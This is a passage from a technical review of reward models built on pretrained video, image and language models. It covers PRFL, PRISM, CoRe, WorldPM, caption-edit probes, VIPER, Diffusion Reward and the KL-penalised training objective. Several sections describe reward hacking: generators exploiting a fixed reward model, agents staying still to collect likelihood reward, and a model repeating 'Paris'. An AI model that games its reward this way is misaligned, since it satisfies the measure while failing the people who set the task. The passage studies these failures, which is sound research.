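| Training | Videos with clear motion | Frames without detected anatomical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 84.2% |
| Real videos only | 44% | 92.8% |
| Real videos and a first-frame reward | 38% | 91.7% |
| PRFL | 68% | 94.7% |

Training on real videos alone gave about half of PRFL's improvement in motion and four fifths of its improvement in anatomy. The reward model contributed the rest. The reward model's contribution is clearer on prompts from VBench, a standard benchmark, where PRFL raised the share of videos with motion from 68% to 76%, while training on real videos alone lowered it to 63%. Thirty people compared videos made from 25 prompts and preferred PRFL's to those from each of the three other training methods.

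Scoring at every noise level seems to matter. When Mi and colleagues scored only the first or only the middle third of the denoising process, the share of videos with motion reached 51%. When they scored only the last third, it reached 44%.

### PRISM: a frozen generator and real comparisons

In *Through the PRISM*, Wu, Po and colleagues (2026) leave the generator's weights unchanged and train only a head with 21.8 million weights, which reads the activations of the generator's first 12 blocks. They tried CogVideoX-2B and two sizes of Wan2.1 as the generator.

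PRISM learns from comparisons of 26,391 pairs of videos from several families of generators. Both videos in a pair come from the same prompt, and three annotators judged each pair on visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. Wu and colleagues discarded every pair in which one video was better in one respect and worse in another, so PRISM's accuracy on their own test pairs is probably higher than it would be on an unfiltered set.

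The program adds the same amount of noise to both videos and uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + 5 exp r(B))

If the two rewards are equal, each video has a one-in-six chance of winning, and there is a two-in-three chance of a tie. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability that A wins is 0.60 and the probability of a tie is 0.38.

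Wu and colleagues tested PRISM on VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of comparisons collected by other researchers. The table leaves out ties and gives noise levels on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Reward model | Noise 989 | Noise 899 | Noise 499 | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoReward (vision-language) | 50.6% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 72.4% |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language) | 49.9% | 50.2% | 53.0% | 77.4% |
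| PRISM, CogVideoX-2B | 51.5% | 60.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| PRISM, Wan2.1-1.3B | 59.6% | 70.0% | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| PRISM, Wan2.1-14B | 60.4% | 72.6% | 75.8% | 74.1% |

PRISM's accuracy, unlike PRFL's, drops sharply when the input is almost all noise, as expected when the prompt can't reveal the answer. At moderate noise, PRISM stays accurate while the vision-language models are close to chance. But Wu and colleagues decoded the noisy latents directly. Estimating the clean video first, as Mi and colleagues did, would have taken another pass through the generator and might have narrowed the gap.

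UnifiedReward beat the best version of PRISM by three points on clean videos. PRISM won on Wu and colleagues' own test set, with 78.8% against 69.3% for VideoReward, but those videos came from the same generators and annotation process as PRISM's training data.

PRISM's most practical use is to stop bad videos early. The generator starts five videos from one prompt, PRISM picks the most promising after a few steps, and only that one is finished. On CogVideoX-2B, picking after 10 of 50 steps raised the VBench score by 0.89 points. The best vision-language model raised it by 0.82 but needed all five finished videos. Picking at random raised it by 0.28 by chance, since its expected gain is zero, so PRISM's 0.07-point lead means little. The savings are more convincing, since PRISM at least matched the best rival on each generator with a quarter to a third of the compute. Picking after one step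 took a tenth of the compute on CogVideoX-2B but was no better than picking at random.

This test probably overstates PRISM's performance. PRISM's training videos also came from VBench prompts, so it may have learned from human judgements of other videos made from the same prompts.

### What the labels and the pretraining each contribute

PRFL and PRISM improve accuracy and reduce computation, but they don't establish label efficiency, because neither paper varied the number of labels. Both used roughly 25,000 human judgements, while VOTP needed about ten. A small head on frozen features might well learn from far fewer comparisons, but nobody has plotted PRISM's accuracy against the size of its training set.

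PRISM combines a pretrained generative model with human comparisons but has no literal prior. Its frozen features limit which rewards the head can represent, as in Bayesian REX, though PRISM's pretraining used no preference labels. PRFL initializes its reward model with the generator's weights.

With the same comparisons, PRISM's accuracy on clean videos from the outside benchmark ranged from 62% to 74%, depending on the generator. Wu and colleagues conclude that better video generators make better reward models, but they tried only three.

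Results for images are less encouraging. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar reward model, DiNa-LRM, on about 800,000 image comparisons. It reached 71.5% accuracy with a 2-billion-weight generator but only 69.9% with a 12-billion-weight one. They suspect that the quality of the preference data limits accuracy more than the generator does, although they didn't search for the best layers in the larger models.

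The DiNa-LRM paper also makes a fairer comparison with vision-language models than either video paper. HPSv3, a vision-language reward model from the group that released DiNa-LRM's training data, reached 74.8% accuracy. Scoring at several noise levels raised DiNa-LRM's accuracy to 72.5%. Although DiNa-LRM was slightly less accurate, using it to train an image generator took about half as much memory.

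In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026), Feng, Guan and colleagues rebuilt PRFL's reward model for images and tested it at t = 0.8. It was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for DiNa-LRM and 68.3% for their own method. Their method learns to reproduce the rankings of existing reward models. *LatSearch* (2026) also takes its targets from existing programs, which score finished videos. Such methods need no new human answers, but they inherit the errors of the models they learn from.

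### Judging videos from the same family

A generator that often draws hands with six fingers may have activations that barely differ between six fingers and five. A reward model that uses those activations would then miss the mistake. Human labels should help, because annotators mark such videos as bad and training adjusts the reward model to use any activations that predict this. But labels can't restore details that the autoencoder has discarded, and they don't cover new kinds of error that appear as the generator changes.

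Mi and colleagues tested their reward model on videos from two other generators, Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo. It was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a version trained on videos from those generators. Its accuracy was lowest on nearly clean videos (70%) and highest under heavy noise (81%). They attribute this to the model having learned the fine textures typical of Wan2.1, which noise hides. However, the version trained on Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo videos also did worst on nearly clean ones. The gap between the two versions was 7 percentage points on nearly clean videos, 16 at intermediate noise and 6 under heavy noise, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

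This test shows that the reward model depends on which generator's videos it was trained on. It can't show whether Wan2.1's features miss Wan2.1's own mistakes, because both versions used those features. Finding out would require training reward models from two different generators on the same labels and checking whether each makes more errors on videos from its own generator's family, which neither paper did.

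Wu and colleagues found that retraining the whole generator makes a reward model more fragile. Retraining raised accuracy on their own test set from 77.9% to 78.4% but cut it on the outside benchmark from 72.9% to 63.2%. They then used each reward model to train a fast version of Wan2.1-1.3B. The reward model built on a frozen generator raised the VBench score of this fast version from 78.9 to 80.9, while the retrained one lowered it to 68.3 and made the videos blurry and washed out, even though the training curves looked normal. PRFL also retrains its blocks and still improved its generator, so retraining doesn't always do this much harm.

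*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on blind spots. Its reward model shares its backbone with the generator it scores, Wan2.1-1.3B. Before the generator had trained on the reward, its videos scored 0.67 on average, higher than the 0.55 for real videos. After 1,000 training steps against a fixed reward model, the generated videos scored 0.78, but the share with clear motion had fallen from 68% to 28%. As in PRFL, the generator also had ordinary training on real videos alongside the reward updates. Without it, the videos collapsed within 100 steps.

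A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary reward hacking, since generators can exploit any fixed reward model. Su and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a reward model built on a different generator. Their two sets of results for a fixed reward after 500 steps also disagree. In one, motion fell and picture quality barely changed, while the other showed the reverse. Long training with DiNa-LRM led to reward hacking too, as the image generator added people nobody had asked for and drifted towards an anime style.

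CoRe tries to prevent this by updating the reward model along with the generator. Between generator updates, the head takes up to ten training steps, learning to rank good real videos above both worse real videos and the generator's latest output. This needs no new human answers because CoRe assumes that the good real video is better. The reward stops pushing the generator once a generated video scores as high as its real counterpart, so training does little to make generated videos better than the real ones. In the main results, the average of six VBench measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1, but the two 600-step runs listed in the appendix average only 81.0 and 81.4.

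## Language reward models built on pretrained language models

PRFL and PRISM apply to video a design that chatbot developers already used for text. Developers turn a language model into a reward model by replacing the layer that outputs next-word probabilities with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. They then train the network on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the usual architecture, in sizes from 350 million to 70 billion weights. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains such a reward model on human comparisons, starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion weights. It got the best results from a single pass through the comparisons.

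These reward models combine a pretrained generative model with human comparisons. They have no stated prior, but their starting weights have a similar effect.

### A small step from the pretrained weights

Let h(x, y) be the list of numbers that the network computes at the last word of a reply y to a prompt x. The reward is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

The new layer w has a few thousand weights, which start at random values. The billions of weights that compute h start at their pretrained values, θ₀, and training changes them to θ₀ + δ.

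The change δ is usually small. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained on roughly 7,000 comparisons in batches of 64, which makes about 110 steps. Their highest learning rate was 0.000005, and their optimiser, AdamW, rarely changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. So hardly any weight can have moved by more than about 0.0006, and typical weights in such models are tens of times larger. For small changes,

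r(x, y) ≈ r₀(x, y) + δ · g(x, y)

Here r₀ is the reward before training, and g is the gradient, or how strongly the reward responds to each weight. The pretrained network determines g. If two replies have similar gradients, any δ changes their rewards by similar amounts, so an answer about one reply also affects the other's reward. This effect is small when the gradients are unrelated.

Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖δ‖² to the loss would make this an actual prior, with a variance of 1/λ for each weight's change. The prior covariance between the changes in two replies' rewards would then be g(A) · g(B)/λ. The result is a Gaussian process like the one Bıyık and colleagues used for mini-golf, except that the pretrained network determines which replies count as similar.

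In practice, developers keep δ small by using a low learning rate and few steps. AdamW's own penalty pulls the weights towards zero rather than θ₀. Stopping early has much the same effect as the penalty on δ above, but the result also depends on the optimiser and the number of steps. The starting weights are therefore a prior only in the loose sense that training on a few thousand comparisons usually reaches only reward functions close to θ₀.

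### Preference-model pretraining

None of the studies in this section tested a pretrained reward model against the same network trained from random weights on the same comparisons, which would directly measure how much generative pretraining reduces the number of human labels needed. The best evidence on label efficiency concerns an extra stage of training on preference-like data, between generative pretraining and training on human comparisons.

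Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this stage preference-model pretraining. They trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion weights on millions of pairs of texts from public websites. For Stack Exchange and Reddit, users' votes determined which text counted as better. For Wikipedia, the better text was the version after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. They then trained each model further (fine-tuned it) on a much smaller data set for the task they cared about.

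With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved average accuracy across seven tasks for models with more than about a billion weights, but didn't help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. A good prior should produce this pattern, because its influence fades as the number of pairs grows. However, only one of the seven tasks, judging summaries, used the kind of human comparisons that chatbot developers collect. Five of the others tested moral judgement, and the last tested common sense.

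The extra stage worked better when the models did not learn the websites' rankings. For every pair in which text A ranked above text B, Askell and colleagues made two new pairs. In one, A labeled "good" ranked above A labeled "bad", and in the other, B labeled "bad" ranked above B labeled "good". This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on one site's ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks texts differently, which would make the ranking too specific a prior.

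### WorldPM: 15 million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how far this extra stage scales. They collected 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, counted the answer with more net votes as the better one, and trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the pairs. Then they measured the models' loss on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources.

On tests that contained well-written replies with planted errors or off-topic content, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, improvement depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.

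On tests of people's opinions about which reply is better, training on more votes didn't help at any model size. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Early in training, the model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more data it relied less on length, while many human and AI raters still favour long replies. But the expert ratings in HelpSteer2, one of the opinion tests, hardly depended on style, and Wang and colleagues leave open why the loss didn't fall there either.

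They also fine-tuned models on three preference data sets of different sizes, with and without first training on the 15 million votes. The table shows our averages of the 18 reward-model test scores they list for each model.

| Fine-tuning comparisons | 7B, no votes | 7B, votes first | 72B, no votes | 72B, votes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
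| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

For the larger model, the benefit of the votes shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.3 as the number of comparisons increases. At both model sizes, 7,000 comparisons with the votes gave a better average than 100,000 without them. This is a substantial reduction in the comparisons needed, though the data sets differ in quality as well as size, and UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI model. The 15 million votes are also human judgements, but they were free for Wang and colleagues because forum users had already cast them.

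In another experiment, they trained the 7-billion-weight model on 800,000 pairs from a single source and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between chatbot replies. The model scored 84.4 when trained on pairs from all of Stack Exchange and 83.3 when trained on pairs from its mathematics board alone. Votes on mathematics answers can hardly teach a network what makes a reply helpful or safe in general, so the language model must already have encoded much of this during pretraining, and the votes gave the reward model a way to use it. The source of the votes still mattered, since the model scored 77.0 when trained on Reddit pairs and 69.0 when trained on Quora pairs.

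### The same comparisons on different base models

Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons but started from 40 different chat models, to isolate the effect of the starting model, called the base model. Meta's Llama 3 was the usual choice at the time. Reward models built on the best alternative of similar size scored between 3% and 14% higher on RewardBench.

Another comparison used several versions of one model with 8 billion weights. The version trained only to predict text scored 72.9. A version also trained to imitate good replies scored 84.2, but further training on preferences lowered the score to 81.6, and training on problems with checkable answers lowered it to 80.2. Imitating replies is still next-word prediction, so generative training produced the best starting point here. But someone had selected those replies because they were good, so the result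 doesn't clearly separate the effect of generative pretraining from that of extra preference data.

A reward model gets value biases as well as accuracy from its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave reward models questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. An earlier study had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Llama's and Gemma's own word probabilities differed in the same way before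 any preference training.

To test whether training on comparisons removes this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. With another data set, about 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons.

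This is the best evidence that starting weights act like a prior, because their influence is largest at first and shrinks as data accumulate. The influence probably lasts so long because comparisons of ordinary chatbot replies rarely show whether someone values love above freedom. Christian and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a restricted correction to them. This may have prolonged the influence by keeping their reward models closer to the starting point than training all the weights would have.

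*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias. Reward models rank replies written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the preference data are the same. This experiment is close to the test that was missing for PRFL, of whether its video reward model misses its own generator's mistakes. But it measured rankings, not errors, so it does not show that the favoured replies were worse.

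### Rewards without human preference labels

If a language model already encodes much of what makes a reply good, comparisons made without human supervision might be enough to elicit that knowledge. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into short passages and split each passage in two. They trained reward models to score the true second half above second halves from other passages. Training on 11 million tokens (words or parts of words) raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points on mathematics.

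The gain depended on which wrong endings the model saw. When the program split passages only between sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. Fan and colleagues explain that this discarded many passages, so the wrong endings mostly came from unrelated pages and were easy to reject. When the program split passages mid-sentence, many wrong endings came from the same page, and the model had to follow the argument to identify the right one.

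In October 2026, members of the same group applied the idea to models that take both images and text (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*). They kept all the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL fixed and trained only a linear probe. The probe averages one layer's activations over all the words of a reply, and the reward is a weighted sum of these averages. For the smallest version of Qwen3-VL, the probe has 2,048 weights.

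Each training pair consists of a caption that a person wrote for an image and a damaged copy of that caption, and the probe learns to score the original higher. In Li and colleagues' example, the red fence beside two brown horses becomes blue. Other copies have shuffled sentences or end with part of another image's caption. In a few pairs, another image's full caption replaces the damaged copy. Editing the text for 22,000 pairs takes 10 seconds on one processor core.

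The table compares the probe on the 32-billion-weight version with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, used as a judge. Each number is the share of comparisons on which the probe or GPT-4o agreed with the benchmark's labels.

| Benchmark | Probe | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| MMRB2, average of four tasks | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Only the lead on VL-RewardBench is too large to be chance. On MMRB2, the same Qwen model scored 64.6% when Li and colleagues asked it to judge the replies directly, so the probe didn't extract all the relevant information in the network. However, the probe needs much less compute because it doesn't generate a written judgement.

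The probe still depends partly on human preferences. Li and colleagues chose which layer to read using labels from Multimodal RewardBench. The best one was 4 to 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. In the version with 4 billion weights, reading that layer instead of the last one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the five categories they use to compare probes. They also used the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba had trained further to give good answers, so the features may reflect human preferences from that stage.

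With the network frozen and 15,000 pairs, the edited captions outperformed RLAIF-V, a curated set of AI-labelled comparisons, by 3 to 4 points on the same five categories. RLAIF-V came out ahead when Li and colleagues retrained the whole network on it, reaching 61.3% against 58.4% for the best-matched probe. Learning from real preference pairs seems to require changing the network's features, while the existing features are enough to detect an edited caption.

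### Two probes with the same score

Because the features are fixed, the mathematics is simpler than for a full network. Suppose the loss includes the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², which again amounts to a Gaussian prior. There is then exactly one best set of weights, and it satisfies

w = (β/λ) · E[ σ(−β w · d) d ]

Here d is the difference between the features of the original and those of the damaged copy, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The term σ(−β w · d) is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong answer. So w is a weighted average of the differences in the training pairs, with more weight on pairs where this probability is higher. Li and colleagues trained with AdamW, whose result also depends on how it scales its steps, so the formula describes their probes only approximately.

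Suppose, as a simplification, that one feature detects wrong colours and another detects wrong counts. If every training pair has a colour edit, the pairs differ only in the first feature, so the probe gives no weight to the second. If every pair has a count edit, the reverse happens. The two probes get the same score on a benchmark where the worse reply gets both the colours and the counts wrong. But if a caption's only error is the number of horses, the first probe scores it the same as a correct caption.

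Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They ranked the edited captions by how much each edit lowered the score from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one probe on the quarter of the pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest, 15,000 pairs each. (The abstract describes them as halves.) On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the large-drop probe scored 60.3% and the small-drop probe 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's questions about hallucination (descriptions of things that aren't in the image), the large-drop probe scored 78.4% and the small-drop probe 72.0%. On the reasoning questions, the small-drop probe did better, scoring 63.4% to the other's 56.8%.

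The 6.4-point gap on the 749 hallucination questions is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The reasoning gap is less certain because it comes from 317 questions. A repeat on the 4-billion-weight version, using 5,000 pairs per probe, gave a hallucination gap of 4.4 points.

What the two sets of edits have in common is less clear. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of the pairs the edit came after the text CLIP processes. The quarter with the smallest drops came from these pairs. The probes may therefore differ because one was trained on early edits and the other on late ones, rather than because one set of errors was easier to see.

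The same pretrained network made both rewards easy to learn, since a couple of thousand weights and 15,000 automatic pairs were enough. The comparisons, not the network, determined which reward the probe learned, and the first benchmark couldn't detect the difference. Changing the optimiser's settings had almost no effect either, as choosing the best of 540 combinations changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points.

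Training on a badly chosen comparison can produce a useless reward. Li and colleagues trained a probe to score captions written by people above captions written by a model. Its choices matched only 36% of Multimodal RewardBench's labels, which is worse than guessing. The probe had learned to recognise human authors, which didn't help on the benchmark because both replies in each pair came from models.

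The pretrained network determines the probe's preferences where the comparisons provide little information. Most of the edits leave a caption's length unchanged, so the probe can't learn from them whether longer replies are better. After training on the same captions, the probe on the 2-billion-weight network favoured short replies and the one on the 8-billion-weight network favoured long ones. In the benchmark's safety category, where the shorter reply is usually correct, the probe on the smaller network scored 99.8% and the one on the larger network scored 18.7%.

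A probe's benchmark score also proved a poor guide to its usefulness. Li and colleagues had a model write 16 captions for each image and used a probe to pick one. On one set of images, the 8-billion-weight probe's picks mentioned an absent object 37.6% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the model's default captions. They then trained a new probe on 3,462 pairs of the models' own outputs that a program had checked for absent objects or wrong answers. Its picks mentioned an absent object 31.2% of the time, though the same program produced both the caption labels and this measure. The new probe scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the comparable probe trained on edited captions.

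## Using the generative model's likelihood as the reward

A generative model already assigns a probability to every text or video, and some methods use that probability as all or part of the reward. The language reward models in the previous section instead learn their scores from comparisons or from automatic substitutes for them.

Using the likelihood as the reward puts a prior on behaviour rather than on reward functions. In the coffee example, a video model trained on footage of waiters would assign a higher probability to a waiter carrying a cup level than to one tilting it. We can learn from a person's answers whether they mind spills, but not how often waiters tilt cups.

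### VIPER: rewarding likely video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) used no comparisons at all in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, VIPER, trains a transformer on videos of experts, with each frame compressed into a grid of codes. The model then stays fixed while an agent learns by trial and error. After each step, the agent receives

r_t = ln p(x_{t+1} | x_{t−k}, …, x_t) + β · (exploration bonus)

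where x_t is the frame at time t and k is the number of earlier frames the model uses. If the model gave the new frame a probability of 0.5, the first term is −0.7. If it gave 0.05, the term is −3.0.

The bonus is there because the most likely behaviour can be unlike anything an expert does. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but real sequences have about 400 tails. The agent should therefore match the whole distribution of expert videos. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's distribution q is from the model's distribution p:

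KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q[ln p(x)] − H(q)

Making this small requires both a high average log-likelihood and a high entropy H(q) (varied behaviour). VIPER replaces the entropy with a standard exploration bonus. When Escontrela and colleagues removed the bonus, the agent's behaviour collapsed.

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 simulated movement tasks, 7 Atari games and 6 robot-arm tasks. Agents trained with VIPER did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in the first two groups, and better on the robot-arm tasks, where the true reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions. VIPER also taught one robot arm a task that the training videos showed only with a different arm. But most of the expert videos came from agents trained on the true reward, and the rest from a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene, so someone had already specified each task. They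 acknowledge that expert videos are hard to get in the real world.

Several failures occurred because a video can be likely under the model without showing good behaviour. The robot arm moves slowly at the start of each demonstration, so neighbouring frames look almost the same. The model therefore gave high likelihoods to an arm that stayed still, and agents learned to do very little until the researchers used only every fourth frame. In Pong, the expert videos never showed the opponent scoring. Once the opponent won a point, the scoreboard no longer matched those videos, and the agent played erratically. Masking the scoreboard helped. Escontrela and colleagues also warn that in an unpredictable environment, an agent may seek out whatever is easiest to predict. They leave adding human preferences to future work.

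### Diffusion Reward: rewarding confident prediction

An expert can do a task well in a way the training videos don't show. In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that VIPER's rewards dropped sharply on new expert videos, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. They attributed the drop to the transformer's limited ability to model complicated scenes and to the use of likelihood itself.

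Their method trains a video diffusion model on expert footage and has it predict the next frame from the last two. The reward is the negative conditional entropy of this prediction:

−H(p(· | history)) = E[ log p(z | history) ]

Here z is a compressed frame sampled from the model, not the frame the agent reached. The idea is that the model's predictions vary much less after familiar, expert-like frames than after unfamiliar ones.

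Suppose the model gives two possible next frames probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. VIPER's reward is −0.11 if the first frame occurs and −2.30 if the second does. Diffusion Reward gives −0.33 in both cases. If the second frame leads somewhere unfamiliar, where the model's prediction is split evenly between two frames, the next reward under Diffusion Reward falls to −0.69. An expert who does something slightly unusual therefore loses little reward under Diffusion Reward, as long as what follows looks familiar.

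Computing the entropy exactly is impractical, so the program generates one sample in 10 denoising steps and uses a bound on its log-likelihood. It rescales this value using the mean and spread for expert videos. The total reward is 0.05 times the rescaled value, plus 0.95 times a novelty bonus, plus 1 for completing the task. On one task, manipulating a pen with a robot hand, Huang and colleagues left out the novelty bonus because it could lead the hand to drop the pen.

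Huang and colleagues tested this on seven tasks with a robot gripper and three with a robot hand. Diffusion Reward improved on the best baseline by 38% on the gripper tasks and 35% on the hand tasks. VIPER did worse than the novelty bonus alone, although rescaling its rewards helped. All the methods also received the reward for completing the task, so none of them learned from video alone.

On the two hardest hand tasks, Huang and colleagues compared entropy and likelihood rewards, using both a diffusion video model and a transformer. Entropy worked better than likelihood, and the diffusion model worked better than the transformer. But when they removed the randomness from the sampling, entropy did only about as well as likelihood with the same diffusion model. Part of entropy's advantage may therefore come from random variation in the reward, which encourages exploration, rather than from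 measuring the model's confidence.

### Later tests

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* retested both methods as baselines for its method, DiTaR. In simulation, every agent also received the benchmark's own reward. The table shows final success rates.

| Learned reward | 12 MetaWorld tasks | 4 ManiSkill tasks | 3 real-robot tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% | not tested |
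| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| ReWiND (predicts progress) | 65.2% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

In simulation, adding either likelihood-based reward was worse than adding nothing. On the real robot, Diffusion Reward overtook VIPER, but only by 8 successes to 5, with 30 attempts per method.

DiTaR's experiments may not show Diffusion Reward, a competing method, at its best, because they used the same exploration setup for every method. When Huang and colleagues varied the weight of the novelty bonus on two hand tasks, Diffusion Reward did much worse if the weight was too high or too low. But altering expert videos in the DiTaR experiments also revealed a more basic problem. Shuffling nearby frames, which destroys the order of the movement, changed Diffusion Reward's average reward by only 0.6% and VIPER's by 10%. Heavy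 changes in lighting, which are irrelevant to the task, changed them by 39% and 50%. DiTaR's reward changed by 22% when frames were shuffled and by 19% when the lighting changed.

Another weakness is that the likelihood can be high even when the agent is making no progress. For example, an arm that stays still in a familiar position can collect a high reward at every step. DiTaR therefore rewards the change in how well the agent's movements fit the model, and agents learned faster this way than when rewarded for the fit itself.

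*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) replaces likelihood with a prediction of time. Its network takes two frames from an expert video and predicts how far apart they are, giving a negative number if they are in reverse order. The reward is the predicted distance from one frame to the next, so standing still should earn about zero and undoing progress should earn a negative reward. With 100 videos per task and an added reward for success, TimeRewarder beat every method it was compared with on 9 of 10 robot-arm tasks. The paper describes VIPER as prone to reward hacking but doesn't include it in the comparison.

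Other recent methods use the generative model to show the agent what to aim for. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an agent for approaching goals taken from generated videos. *Dream2Reward* (2026) predicts how a scene would change if the robot succeeded and compares the real change with that prediction.

### Adding a reward learned from comparisons

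Chatbot developers combine a likelihood with human preferences. They fit a reward model r to comparisons, and then train the language model to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the original model produces the text x, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. If r were zero everywhere, the best policy would be π₀ itself, just as VIPER trains its agent to copy the video model.

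The best policy for any r has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β log [π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z

The penalty is the average of β log [π(x)/π₀(x)] over texts drawn from π. Substituting both into J, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

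The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an agent's whole trajectories.

Suppose a model can summarise an article in three ways, and the reward model badly overrates one of them, a string of repeated words.

| Output | Reward | π₀ | π*, β = 2 | π*, β = 1 | π*, β = 0.5 | No penalty |
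| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate summary | 2 | 20% | 40% | 61% | 32% | 0% |
| Vague summary | 0 | 79.9% | 59% | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated words | 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 65% | 100% |

With β = 1, the weights before dividing by Z are 0.2 × e² = 1.48, 0.799 × 1 = 0.80 and 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.15. They add up to 2.43, so the accurate summary gets 1.48/2.43 = 61%. The original model makes the accurate summary 200 times as likely as the repeated words, which outweighs the reward model's error until β falls below about 0.57. As β falls further, the penalty weakens and the model produces mostly the repeated words.

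### The pretrained model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The pretrained model π₀ is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a given network can represent.

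They argue that this explains why the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy produces only the text or texts with the highest score, which they call distribution collapse. In an example from the blog version of the paper, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". It repeated "Paris" as often as possible, although one mention would have been enough.

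Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

In this reading, π₀ is a literal prior, but over texts. The Bradley–Terry loss fits r to the comparisons before the formula is applied, and it doesn't use π₀'s probabilities. Collecting more comparisons therefore doesn't by itself weaken π₀'s influence, whereas it would weaken the influence of a prior over reward functions. π₀'s influence depends on β and the size of the rewards. The likelihood would become a prior over reward functions if the reward were fitted as a penalised correction to β log π₀(x), but the standard method doesn't do this.

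### Direct preference optimisation

Given a trained model and the model it was trained from, the formula for r(x) in the derivation also gives the reward for which the trained model would be optimal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) used this to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

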